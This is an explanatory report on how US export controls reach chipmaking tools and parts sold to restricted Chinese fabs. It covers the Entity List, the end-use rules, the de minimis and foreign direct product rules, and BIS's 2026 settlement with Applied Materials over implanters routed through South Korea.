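# How US chipmaking equipment and parts reach restricted Chinese fabs through foreign partners and shell companies, and who is liable under US law

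## What do the US controls forbid, and whom do they bind?

The United States restricts the supply of chipmaking machines, spare parts, software and some technical support to certain Chinese chip factories. In most cases, a seller must first get a licence from the US government, which may refuse. Restricted factories have continued to obtain American equipment through distributors, contractors, sellers' foreign subsidiaries, and their own sister companies that were not on any US list. Some of these sales broke US law, but the rules allowed others.

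Chip factories, or fabs, make chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Machines lay films on the wafer, print patterns on them with light, etch material away, shoot charged atoms into the silicon, clean it and measure the result. They repeat most of these steps many times. Five companies sell an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five in 2024, up 66 percent from 2022, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which obtained the companies' own figures.

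Chipmaking machines need upkeep after they are bought. Pumps, valves and seals wear out, gases and chemicals run low, and settings drift until someone who knows the tool corrects them. Fabs rely on the toolmakers for much of this work, and the House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that fabs cannot keep their lines commercially competitive without a continuing relationship with them. A restriction on supply can therefore hurt even a fab that is already full of American machines. For example, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, bought 180 tools from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020, and many of them are still running, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026).

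### A duty that travels with the goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and BIS issues them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

The EAR impose obligations on a seller only if the item or activity is "subject to the EAR", meaning within US export jurisdiction. Even if the item is, the seller may not need a licence. For example, a pencil in Ohio is subject to the EAR, but its owner can post it to most of the world without a licence. A lot of confusion about chip controls comes from treating jurisdiction and the licence requirement as a single step.

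BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines three kinds of movement that can require a licence. Take a vacuum pump made in Massachusetts:

- Sending it from Massachusetts to South Korea is an export.
- Sending it on from South Korea to China is a reexport, a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another.
- Passing it from one Shanghai company to another is an in-country transfer, which means a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country.

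If the pump only passes through South Korea on its way to Shanghai, BIS treats the shipment as an export to China.

The pump also never stops being American. Items of US origin are subject to the EAR "wherever located", with no expiry date and no exception for a second or third owner. A South Korean distributor with no American staff, office or shareholders therefore needs a licence to send the pump to a restricted Chinese fab, if an American seller would have needed one. So does the Shanghai company that hands it across town. The basic prohibition in the EAR begins "No person may", and BIS applies it to foreign companies as well as American ones: its 2026 order on Applied Materials names the company's South Korean subsidiary as a respondent beside the parent. Nor can a foreign seller answer that the sale was legal at home, since complying with local law does not relieve anyone of the US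 requirement. (Whether BIS can collect a penalty from a company with nothing in the United States is a different and harder matter.)

### What the item is

The Commerce Control List sorts sensitive items into classes, each with an export control classification number (ECCN). In 3B001, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for production and test equipment. 3B001 covers many of the most capable chipmaking tools, and a seller generally needs a licence to send them to any fab in China, regardless of who owns the fab or what it makes.

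Much of the ordinary chipmaking equipment falls under ECCN 3B991, a classification on the Commerce Control List that does not by itself trigger a licence requirement for China. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list, such as many common parts, are classified as EAR99. BIS found that most of the tools Applied Materials sold to SMIC between 2016 and 2020 were 3B991 or EAR99, and the company exported them with the notation "No License Required".

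These labels apply to parts of a machine as well as to whole machines. The same order describes Applied's ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon. The parts of a single implanter for a customer in Shanghai could fall into three legal categories. Most of the core modules came under 3B991, but the facilities module of the high-current models was EAR99. The outer enclosure and the unit that feeds in wafers came from factories in Asia and were not subject to the EAR.

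### Who receives it

BIS's Entity List names companies and other parties that may receive specified items only under licence. A party can be listed if there is a reasonable belief that it is involved in, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury generally decides which parties to list.

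Each entry states which items need a licence and how officials will judge applications. For SMIC, the requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items such as ordinary bolts. *Commerce Adds Seventy Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* (2020), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, explains that the requirement applies whether the listed company is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee or the end user. A licence is therefore still needed if an unlisted company buys goods that end up with SMIC, or if SMIC buys goods and has them shipped to an unlisted company.

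Suppliers can still ship to a listed company if they have a licence. BIS gave SMIC a permissive licensing policy and continued to grant licences for equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Applied Materials alone filed more than 100 applications for SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022. The presence of an American tool that reached SMIC after its listing therefore does not prove a violation, because the shipment may have been licensed.

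The list is weak because it identifies companies by name. BIS can also list an address alone, for instance where several listed companies share one, and the restriction then covers every company using that address. But a business that merely shares an owner with a listed company is not automatically covered. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend the limits to companies owned 50 percent or more by listed parties. BIS has suspended the rule, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

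Listing is also a political decision, and the government can delay it. In June 2026, TechNews' *DeepSeek、長鑫存儲逃過一劫？* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the US government had paused listing the memory-chip maker CXMT, the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms. Reuters' sources said officials had been preparing the additions since the previous year.

### What it will be used for

Section 744.23 of the EAR (BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*) requires licences based on what happens inside a factory, even if its owner is not on a restricted-party list. It covers Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. "Advanced-node" chips are, roughly, processors at the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, flash memory with 128 or more layers, and working memory at about 18 nanometres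 or below.

A seller needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 parts, if it knows the item will be used to make chips at a Chinese facility that produces advanced-node chips. The test applies to the facility, so a spare part for a machine that makes only older chips still needs a licence if the same facility also produces advanced-node chips.

Now suppose the seller knows the goods are for chipmaking in China but doesn't know how advanced the facility is. A narrower requirement applies, covering chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology in the electronics category of the Commerce Control List. This is where the modest 3B991 label turns out to matter. A 3B991 tool needs a licence in this situation and an EAR99 part does not. For the tool seller, then, not knowing is no safe harbour, a point that the law firm Winston & Strawn stressed when the rule first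 appeared, in Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China’s Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). ("Knowledge" in the EAR is wider than certainty and includes awareness of a high probability.)

Leaving aside a separate rule on military buyers, the three grounds combine as follows for a shipment to a Chinese-owned fab.

| The fab | 3B001 tool | 3B991 tool | EAR99 part |
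|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted, and the seller knows it makes only older chips | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| Unlisted, and the seller does not know whether it makes advanced chips | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| Unlisted, and the seller knows it makes advanced chips | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| On the Entity List for all items subject to the EAR | Licence | Licence | Licence |

A 3B991 tool can ship to one fab without a licence but need one for the fab next door. The restricted fab therefore has an obvious reason to present itself in the paperwork as the unrestricted one.

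Section 744.23 also requires a licence for items on the Commerce Control List that will help to develop or produce most kinds of chipmaking equipment in China. The same applies to work in a third country if the company doing it has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. This part of the section does not cover EAR99 items. The advanced-chip part generally does not cover packaging or testing finished chips, unless the work changes the chip's technology level.

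No licence exception is available for the advanced-fab requirements. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial for companies headquartered in China, and a presumption of approval for fabs in China that belong to American or allied companies and have no Chinese majority owner.

### Letters to individual companies

Without a new rule or listing, BIS can tell a company in a letter that it now needs a licence for a named customer, item or use. The trade calls these "is-informed" letters. Under section 744.23, a senior BIS official can also give the notice orally, as long as a written version follows within two working days.

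On 25 September 2020, Applied Materials received a letter from BIS requiring a licence for certain items going to SMIC, including 3B991 equipment, because BIS saw an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military end use. BIS did not add SMIC to the Entity List until almost three months later, but in the meantime Applied needed licences for goods it had previously shipped to SMIC without them.

More recent letters concern Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported in April 2026 that the Commerce Department had told at least a handful of companies to halt certain shipments to two Hua Hong facilities. Her sources believed that Lam, Applied and KLA were among the recipients. Hua Hong's website lists one of the facilities, Fab 6 in Shanghai, as a 28/22-nanometre plant, which would put it on the permitted side of the advanced-chip threshold. US officials suspected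 otherwise, and Reuters sources described 7-nanometre development there. Until it received the letter, a supplier could have relied on the website and claimed to be shipping in good faith.

These letters are fast, but each one puts only its recipient on notice. Letters sent in 2022 to Nvidia, AMD and the three American toolmakers later became rules for everyone, but Freifeld notes that under the Trump administration letters have not always led to general rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who welcomed the Hua Hong letters, told her that they would need to cover shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries "to have any effect". The general requirements of section 744.23 still bind companies that have not received a letter.

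### How the controls accumulated

BIS began by restricting named companies. In May 2019 it added Huawei, the telecommunications group that also designs chips, to the Entity List. It added SMIC on 18 December 2020, as one of 77 additions, citing China's military-civil fusion doctrine, which joins civilian industry to military development, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and companies of concern in the Chinese military industry.

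In October 2022 BIS moved from restricting named entities to restricting end uses. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argued that advanced chips and the equipment to make them were helping China to modernise its military, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights. The rule introduced the advanced-chip end-use controls and new limits on what Americans could do for Chinese fabs. It largely left older chips alone, which Winston & Strawn read as deliberate. On 17 October 2023 BIS released two revisions. One of them, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), answered public comments on the equipment controls and tightened them.

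The December 2024 amendments extended the controls to more foreign production and to the software keys that unlock a machine or renew its software licence. A key now has the same classification as the hardware or software it unlocks, so if a fab is added to the Entity List after buying a tool, the next renewal key may need an export licence even though the original sale did not. BIS's newest chip rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals mainly with AI chips and the data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to them, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

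### Where US jurisdiction comes from

These requirements apply only if US law covers the transaction. Most often it does because the goods are in the United States, originated there, or are foreign goods with enough controlled American content to exceed the threshold in the de minimis rule.

Some activities of US citizens, residents and companies are also subject to the EAR, wherever those people are. The US persons rule restricts their support for certain Chinese chipmaking even when no American item is involved. Foreign-made goods can also be subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rules if the factory that made them relied on specified American technology, software or equipment.

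If one of these rules does not apply to a seller, another may still apply. The first and the last do not cover a pump built abroad with no American parts or technology. But if an American company sends its engineers to install that pump in an advanced Chinese fab, their work can require a licence even though the pump does not.

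## When is a tool finished abroad still American?

A pump made in Massachusetts stays American wherever it is shipped. It is less clear whether a large machine is American when workers start it in one country and finish it in another, with parts from several more. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, a foreign-made tool with American parts is usually subject to the EAR only if controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of its value. So a company that could turn an American tool into a foreign one might be able to ship it to a listed Chinese fab without a licence.

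Applied Materials believed that a tool begun in the US would no longer count as American if it was finished abroad. In 2021 and 2022 its South Korean subsidiary sent SMIC the core equipment of 54 ion implanters, which Applied had begun building in Massachusetts, without a licence. BIS concluded that the equipment had been American all along, and in February 2026 the company agreed to pay $252.5 million.

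### One machine, two factories

Applied builds its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, at a plant run by its subsidiary Varian Semiconductor Equipment. Until September 2020, the plant made the core modules and shipped them straight to SMIC. In spring 2020, Applied's export compliance staff, the Global Trade Group, began to discuss moving part of the work to South Korea, a plan they called "dual-build". They expected new US restrictions on military customers and thought SMIC might be one of those customers.

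The last unlicensed shipment from Gloucester to SMIC left on 21 September 2020. Four days later Applied received the BIS letter that required a licence for 3B991 equipment going to SMIC. That day the Global Trade Group told senior executives that the company could no longer export, reexport or transfer certain US-origin items to SMIC. The next day a managing director at Varian told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on South Korea, according to the order BIS published in 2026.

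Applied estimated that its implanter sales to SMIC were worth $112 million to $150 million a year, and that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year. It applied for licences to keep shipping from Gloucester, but the applications were slow and competitors were telling SMIC that they could deliver at once. SMIC's leaders also pressed Applied, telling it that implanters were the bottleneck in the expansion of SMNC, a SMIC subsidiary in Beijing. SMNC went on to receive 29 of the 54 machines.

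The dual-build process varied from one shipment to the next, but it generally ran as follows.

1. SMIC placed an order, and Gloucester began building the modules.
2. Gloucester shipped the partly built modules to Applied Materials Korea, along with the parts needed to finish them, including power supplies, controllers and operating software. Some of these parts were foreign-made, but they came out of Gloucester's stock.
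3. Workers in South Korea, some of them from a local contractor called Global Engineering, completed the modules and tested them.
4. Applied Materials Korea shipped the modules to SMIC.
5. At SMIC's fab in China, installers joined the modules to an outer enclosure and a factory interface, the unit that feeds in wafers. Both had come separately from Singapore.

There were small exceptions. Applied's lawyers told BIS that a high-voltage power supply, a cable and a few minor parts may sometimes have gone to South Korea without passing through Gloucester. The facilities module of the high-current models needed no work in South Korea and was stored there before going on to China unmodified.

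Before 2021, the South Korean plant mainly refurbished implanters. Applied enlarged it and the contractor's plant for a process it used only for SMIC. Every other customer still received new implanting equipment from Gloucester, where Applied was expanding production at the same time.

Applied's export software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC. Under company policy, staff manually released those that met the criteria on an internal checklist, which set out the company's theory of why the equipment was no longer American.

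The first implanter left South Korea on 23 March 2021 and the last on 3 June 2022. BIS valued the equipment in the 54 shipments at about $118.5 million. It also counted two attempted shipments, in November 2020 and July 2022, worth an estimated $3.9 million each, for a total of 56 violations and about $126 million. The November 2020 attempt violated only the requirement in the letter, because SMIC was not yet on the Entity List. The July 2022 attempt and all 54 shipments violated the Entity List requirement.

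### What a foreign-made tool gains

The detour through South Korea made sense only because of the de minimis rule, which usually sets a 25 percent threshold for goods going to China. The threshold is 10 percent for a few heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran. BIS's chip rule of November 2026 amends the same part of the regulations, but the summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mentions no change to the 25 percent threshold.

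Controlled content is a much narrower category than American content. To find it, the manufacturer classifies each American part in the tool and counts only those that would need a licence if sent to the destination on their own. This check uses the part's classification and the destination country, and leaves out part 744 of the EAR, which contains the Entity List requirements, the military end-use rule and the advanced-fab controls. A part that needs a licence only because the customer is SMIC therefore doesn't count. *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* (2026), by the US law firm Wiggin and Dana, confirms that SMIC's listing was irrelevant to the calculation when Applied made its shipments.

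American parts classified as 3B991 or EAR99 normally need no licence for China, so a foreign-made tool could consist mostly of such parts and still have no controlled American content. Applied's modules carried these two classifications, though the parts inside them may have had others. If BIS had accepted that the finished equipment was South Korean, much of its American content might not have counted toward the de minimis test. Dibble and McBride (2026), in *Export Enforcement Update*, read the BIS order as suggesting that the equipment would have failed that test anyway. That reading seems doubtful, since BIS calculated no percentage and held that the test did not apply.

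An American part must also be "incorporated" in the foreign tool. Under the BIS guidelines, this means that the part is essential to the tool's functioning, that sales of the tool customarily include it, and that the seller reexports the two together. So the rule doesn't cover an American spare part that the manufacturer ships to the fab a year later. The spare is a US-origin item, for which there is no threshold. The rule also doesn't cover US-origin software that the manufacturer ships separately from the tool.

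The calculation itself is a division:

controlled US share = (value of controlled US parts ÷ value of the finished tool) × 100

The parts are valued at their market price where the tool is made, and the tool at its market price where it is sold. If a parent company sells parts to its foreign subsidiary at a discount, the subsidiary must value them at the price an unrelated customer would pay. Otherwise the group could get under the threshold by underpricing the parts.

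Suppose a manufacturer in Malaysia builds two tools and sells each for $10 million to a Chinese fab that is on the Entity List for all items subject to the EAR. Both tools are truly foreign-made, and no other rule brings them under US law.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled US parts | $2.0 million | $2.6 million |
| Other US parts | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Foreign parts, labour, overheads and profit | $5.0 million | $4.4 million |
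| Price | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Controlled US share | 20 percent | 26 percent |
| Subject to the EAR? | No | Yes |
| Licence needed for this fab? | No | Yes |

Half of Tool A's value is American, but the manufacturer can ship it without asking the US government. Tool B contains $600,000 more in controlled parts, which makes the whole tool subject to the EAR, including parts with no connection to the United States. If controlled parts made up exactly 25 percent of its value, or $2.5 million, Tool B would not be subject to the EAR. The manufacturer might still be able to sell Tool B to an unlisted fab without a licence, depending on the tool's classification and what the fab makes.

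The manufacturer does this calculation itself and must keep a record of its method. BIS requires an advance report only when a company relies on the rule for technology, so it may not see the figures for machines unless it investigates.

Labour is part of the price of a finished tool, but it never counts as US content. In a footnote to the Applied order, BIS said labour costs are irrelevant both to the de minimis analysis, which considers only controlled US-origin content, and to whether a tool is of US origin. This weakened Applied's argument, which relied heavily on the number of hours worked in South Korea.

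### Why the work in South Korea did not change the origin

Applied took its test from customs law. Customs officials assign imported goods a country of origin, for example to decide which tariff applies. They choose the country where the goods were "substantially transformed", meaning that they emerged from manufacturing with a new name, character or use. The complexity of the work and the hours it took can both matter, according to *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs’ Substantial Transformation Test*, an analysis by the US law firm ArentFox Schiff.

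The Global Trade Group accepted that the restricted American parts could not go to SMIC from any country in their original form. But it reasoned that assembly and testing in South Korea had turned them into a new, South Korean item. The de minimis rule would then apply to that item, and the group believed the item satisfied it.

The EAR define neither "U.S. origin" nor "foreign made", and companies had widely adopted the customs test to fill the gap, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). BIS had published very little about the question before.

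BIS rejected the theory because the words "substantial transformation" appear nowhere in the EAR. It did not decide whether the implanters would have passed the customs test. They might well have failed, since Fenwick points out that US customs officials are generally sceptical of mere assembly when the goods already had their essential character. If they did pass, the same machine would be South Korean for customs purposes and American for export controls. ArentFox Schiff expects this to cause confusion but few practical problems, because the two determinations serve different purposes.

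BIS looked instead at where production started and where the parts came from. The Gloucester plant began work when SMIC placed an order, then exported everything needed to finish the job, solely to supply SMIC. On those facts, BIS held that items "on which production begins in the United States" do not become foreign-made through "further assembly and testing in a foreign country" when the work abroad involves "little or no foreign-origin parts that were shipped to the foreign location" from outside the United States.

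Under that test, a foreign-made part helps to make a tool foreign only if it also arrives from outside the United States. If Applied kept a Japanese-made controller in Gloucester and then sent it to South Korea with the modules, the controller would not support the argument that the finished equipment was foreign. It might have done so if it had been shipped directly from Japan.

For BIS, this settled the matter before it reached the de minimis rule. An exporter must first ask whether an item is of US origin. If it is, the exporter goes straight to the licence requirements, whatever the percentage of American content. BIS still explained the de minimis rule, in a passage it labelled "purely informative". The rule covers American parts incorporated in a foreign tool, and BIS found no foreign tool, because workers in South Korea had fitted parts from Massachusetts into partly built modules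 from Massachusetts.

Applied had stretched its theory so far that it treated equipment as South Korean even though the facilities modules, which were part of that equipment, had only been stored in South Korea.

### The pieces from Singapore

BIS accepted that the implanter's enclosure and factory interface were outside the EAR, because they were foreign-made and neither the de minimis rule nor the foreign direct product rules covered them.

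Export jurisdiction attaches to the item that someone ships, so a foreign item does not become American because it is useful to an American machine. The foreign items here provided automation and safety features, and nobody could have operated the implanter safely without them. They were also bound for the same listed customer and formed part of the same machine, but none of this made them American.

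| | Core modules | Enclosure and factory interface |
|---|---|---|
| Where production began | Massachusetts | Asia |
| Shipped to SMIC from | South Korea | Singapore |
| Passed through the United States? | Yes | No |
| Subject to the EAR in 2020–2022? | Yes | No |
| Licence needed for SMIC after December 2020? | Yes | No |

Applied also could not count the Singapore pieces toward the modules' foreign content, because the pieces joined the modules only in China, after the modules had been reexported from South Korea.

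BIS was applying the rules in force from 2020 to 2022. Fenwick notes that it has since widened the foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, so a company shipping similar pieces today would have to check them against the current rules.

### The settlement

Applied admitted the conduct BIS described and agreed to pay $252,500,300, which was twice the value of the equipment and the most the law allowed. BIS (2026) said the penalty was the second-highest in its history and that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer worked for the company.

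Maximum penalties are uncommon in settlements, where BIS usually gives some credit for mitigating factors, according to Dibble and McBride. The export lawyer Fisher-Owens told the research firm Kharon (2026) that BIS probably saw no real mitigation in this case and believed that large companies ignore small penalties. Even so, the penalty was only about 1 percent of Applied's revenue in fiscal 2022, and about a quarter of what the company thought it would lose in a single year without SMIC.

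BIS also imposed a harsher sanction, a three-year denial of Applied's export privileges, but suspended it. BIS can activate the denial if Applied fails to pay or to complete two audits of its compliance programme, covering its China-related equipment shipments in 2026 and 2027. Dibble and McBride call such a denial "effectively the death penalty" for a company that depends on exports. The threat is limited because, as ArentFox Schiff observes, the suspension does not depend on Applied avoiding new violations.

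Lawyers disagree about whether BIS accused Applied of evading the rules. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) reports that the agency cited evidence of "active evasion", while ArentFox Schiff writes that it made no such accusation. The order supports ArentFox Schiff. BIS charged the company with unlicensed reexports and attempts, and found 56 violations even though it repeatedly attributed the dual-build process to a misunderstanding of the law.

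Applied had also been under criminal investigation, which Reuters reported in 2023, and had received subpoenas from the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On the day of the settlement, Applied Materials (2026) announced that both had closed their inquiries without action. Neither agency confirmed this to Freifeld and Ward of Reuters, as the Justice Department did not immediately respond and the SEC declined to comment. The claim is still fairly credible because the company repeated it in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a formal filing to the SEC itself.

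### How much foreign work is enough?

In the settlement, Applied gave up its right to a hearing and to judicial review, so no judge has considered whether BIS read its own regulations correctly. Other companies have only the agency's account of one unusual set of facts to guide them.

Their lawyers have complained that this gives them little guidance. BIS ruled out one test without supplying a general replacement. ArentFox Schiff calls the case a classic example of "bad facts make bad law" and says BIS has told companies little beyond not to do exactly what Applied did. The complaint is fair for future cases, as small changes to the facts show.

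Suppose Applied had assembled nothing in Gloucester and had shipped a complete kit of loose parts to South Korea, one of the cases Wiggin and Dana raises. BIS's test covers items whose production begins in the United States, and production would have begun in South Korea. But every part would still have come from Massachusetts, so BIS could object, as it did in the actual case, that there was no foreign content to incorporate the American parts into.

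The order does not settle what would happen if Gloucester had partly built the modules but their most important remaining parts had gone to South Korea directly from Japan. That would be more than "little or no" foreign content, but BIS gave no figure for how much would be enough and did not explain whether one vital part counts for more than many minor ones. Wiggin and Dana also ask what would happen if engineers in South Korea had designed the tool and the American plant had supplied only partly assembled equipment, which the order does not address either.

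The most awkward question is whether motive matters. BIS stressed that Applied had set up the process to keep selling to a single listed customer. But in the footnote where it dismissed labour costs, BIS wrote that its jurisdiction over US-origin goods depends "solely" on their location or country of origin. If that is right, a company that split its production the same way for all its customers, simply to save money, should be treated the same way as Applied, though nothing in the order guarantees this.

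A company in doubt can ask BIS, which has sole authority under its regulations to decide whether an item is subject to the EAR. But under the same regulations, companies should not rely on BIS's advisory opinions as decisions on that question.

These doubts don't help Applied much. Its modules began in Massachusetts, nearly all their parts came from there, and some of the modules only sat in a warehouse in South Korea. Any sensible test would probably have counted them as American. Foreign origin also now helps a company in Applied's position less, because BIS has since cut the de minimis threshold to zero for many chipmaking tools that contain an American chip and are going to fabs such as SMIC's.

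## How can US law reach a tool made entirely abroad?

Suppose a company builds an etching machine in Malaysia from Malaysian, Japanese and Taiwanese parts. The machine contains nothing American, so its controlled US share is zero, and it has never been in the United States. The company may still need a US licence to ship it to a Chinese fab, because American technology was used to make the machine or one of its parts.

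Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made tool is subject to the EAR if it meets two conditions. The tool must have a production link to specified US technology or software, and its destination or a party to the sale must be covered by the rule. Even then, the seller may not need a licence, because the separate licence requirements exempt many shipments from allied countries.

In *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, Hamamoto (2026) of TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that sells export-compliance software, counts 11 versions of the rule in section 734.9 of the EAR. Three of them matter most for chipmaking tools. Two of those three apply only when BIS has attached a numbered footnote to the relevant Entity List entry.

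| Version | Foreign-made goods covered | What the seller must know |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei version (footnote 1), 2020 | Any item | A footnote 1 company is a party to the transaction, or the item will go into, or help to make or develop, something that such a company produces, buys or orders |
| Footnote 5 version, December 2024 | Most chipmaking equipment on the Commerce Control List, including most 3B991 tools | A footnote 5 company, or a company at a Chinese facility making advanced processors or working memory, is a party to the transaction, or the tool will go into equipment that it produces, buys or orders |
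| Equipment version, December 2024 | Specified high-end tools in 3B001 and 3B002 | The tool is going to Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China |

### The production test

A "direct product" is what someone makes directly by using a technology or a piece of software. Each version lists the classes of technology and software that count, so a link to just any American know-how is not enough. Under the current text from BIS, a tool can meet the production test in these ways:

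1. The tool is itself the direct product of listed technology or software. For example, a factory in Singapore builds it from controlled American design files.
2. The factory that made the tool, or a "major component" of that factory, is the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.
3. The tool contains something that came from such a factory. Only the footnote 5 and equipment versions include this condition.

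Chips can meet the test even if the equipment used to make them comes from outside the United States. For example, a Taiwanese fab's chips can meet it if the fab makes them with a machine that a Japanese company built from listed American technology. Hamamoto finds that manufacturers often miss this because they check their products for American parts but don't check where the technology behind their production equipment came from.

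The Malaysian etching machine's control board carries a chip from a fab in Taiwan, which used an American machine to deposit films on the wafer. The American machine was essential to making the chip, and the etching machine contains that chip, so the etching machine meets the production test under both December 2024 versions. It would still meet the test if the only American equipment had been used to test the finished chip, because BIS counts packaging and testing as part of chip production.

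The toolmaker may not know which machines made the chips on a control board it bought from a supplier. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which created the two newer versions of the rule, therefore presumes that "any integrated circuit has been produced using at least one U.S. tool" of the relevant kind. If a covered tool contains even one chip, the seller has a red flag that it must resolve before shipping.

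In principle the seller can show that the presumption is wrong, but it would need to trace every chip in the tool through fabrication, packaging and testing. BIS offers a model certificate that suppliers can sign to say whether an item could fall under the rule. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not consider it sufficient due diligence by itself.

The Huawei version is narrower in this respect. BIS advises that a part covered by an Entity List version doesn't necessarily bring the product containing it under the EAR, although the seller must check the other versions and the de minimis rule. The Huawei version therefore doesn't cover a tool just because it contains a chip. The toolmaker must have used listed technology, software or production equipment to make the tool itself.

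### Where the tool is going, and who is involved

The Huawei version covers any foreign-made item, however ordinary, that meets its production test. As with the Entity List itself, it applies whatever role the footnote 1 company has in the sale, from purchaser to end user. It also applies when the company has no role in the sale, if the seller knows that the item will help to produce a component the company has ordered. On a plain reading, a foreign toolmaker could need a US licence to equip an independent fab that makes Huawei's chips.

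The footnote 5 version covers fewer goods because they must fall within listed classes of chipmaking equipment, which include some specially designed parts and accessories. BIS uses the footnote for companies that it says support, or could support, Chinese production of advanced chips. Hamamoto counted 16 companies under the footnote when BIS introduced it and the same number on 1 October 2026.

This version originally applied only to companies with the footnote. A few weeks later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) amended the December rules. The text now also covers companies at unlisted Chinese facilities that make advanced processors or working memory. It doesn't cover facilities that make only advanced flash memory, although section 744.23 treats those chips as advanced too.

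The suspended Affiliates Rule would again widen the footnote versions of the foreign direct product rule, extending them to any company it covers that has at least one owner with the relevant footnote on the Entity List.

The equipment version can apply even when no listed company is involved. The seller only has to know that the tool is going to China or another covered destination, which it will almost always know. A fab's promise to make only older chips does not exempt the tool from this version.

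In all three versions, the seller's knowledge is part of the test for jurisdiction. An American pump is subject to the EAR even if the buyer has completely deceived the seller, but a foreign-made tool that only the footnote 5 version could cover is not subject to the EAR until the seller has knowledge of the relevant customer or facility. A Malaysian company convincingly deceived by an unlisted buyer may therefore have a defence that a seller of the American pump would lack.

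### The zero-percent threshold

The production test covers chips made abroad on equipment derived from American technology, but it does not neatly cover American chips, because they are not foreign products. BIS closed this gap through the de minimis rule by removing the 25 percent threshold for chipmaking tools that contain certain US-origin chips, so even one such chip can bring a tool under US export controls.

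The zero threshold has two parts, which match the two newer versions of the foreign direct product rule:

- For the high-end tools in the equipment version, it applies to shipments to Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, unless an exemption removes the licence requirement.
- For other chipmaking equipment in category 3B of the Commerce Control List, it applies if the customer has footnote 5, or if the seller knows that a facility in one of those places will use the tool to make advanced processors or working memory.

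The American chip must also be in the electronics, computer or telecommunications categories of the list, but its price does not matter. Tool A, the $10 million machine in the earlier example, had a controlled US share of 20 percent, and its Malaysian manufacturer could ship it to a listed fab without a licence. But the manufacturer needs a licence if the fab's listing has footnote 5, the tool is in category 3B, and its control board contains even one $10 American chip from those categories.

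Replacing that chip with a Taiwanese one would probably not help. The zero threshold would no longer apply to the tool, but the footnote 5 version would, because BIS would presume that the Taiwanese fab had used relevant equipment.

BIS already had a zero threshold for some lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, if they will be used to develop or make advanced processors. The zero threshold does not apply if the country that first exported the machine has put it on its own control list and can therefore stop the sale itself.

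### What American companies' foreign plants could sell before December 2024

The text of BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* in force in November 2024 had no equipment version and no footnote 5 version. An American toolmaker with a factory in Southeast Asia could use this gap. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, October 2024) described how, using the example of an etching chamber that was essential to the newest transistor designs and that Lam Research could not export to China from its US factories.

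Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, were openly arguing for tighter controls. They wrote that Lam could legally sell the same chamber from its plant in Malaysia to an advanced Chinese fab, even one on the Entity List, as long as no US persons took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. They also wrote that Applied Materials and KLA did the same from Singapore, and that makers of equipment parts had moved production abroad too.

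They published no shipment records, so their account is better evidence of what the rules allowed than of what any company sold. Each sale also had to meet conditions that they mention briefly or not at all. The tool had to be truly foreign-made, which Applied's implanters for SMIC were not. Its controlled American content could not exceed 25 percent. It had to fall outside an older national-security version of the rule, which already covered some foreign products made using US technology and going to China.

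BIS described a similar pattern without naming any toolmaker. It found that Chinese "entities of concern" had continued to buy chipmaking equipment produced outside the United States, including equipment made with US technology, software or tools. The new versions of the rules took effect on 2 December 2024, and companies had until 31 December to comply.

Since then, Lam's Malaysian plant has needed a licence to send a covered high-end chamber anywhere in China, unless Malaysia adopts equivalent controls. It also needs a licence to send a more ordinary chamber to a footnote 5 fab if that chamber is on the footnote 5 list. Moving production to Malaysia therefore no longer makes much difference to these sales.

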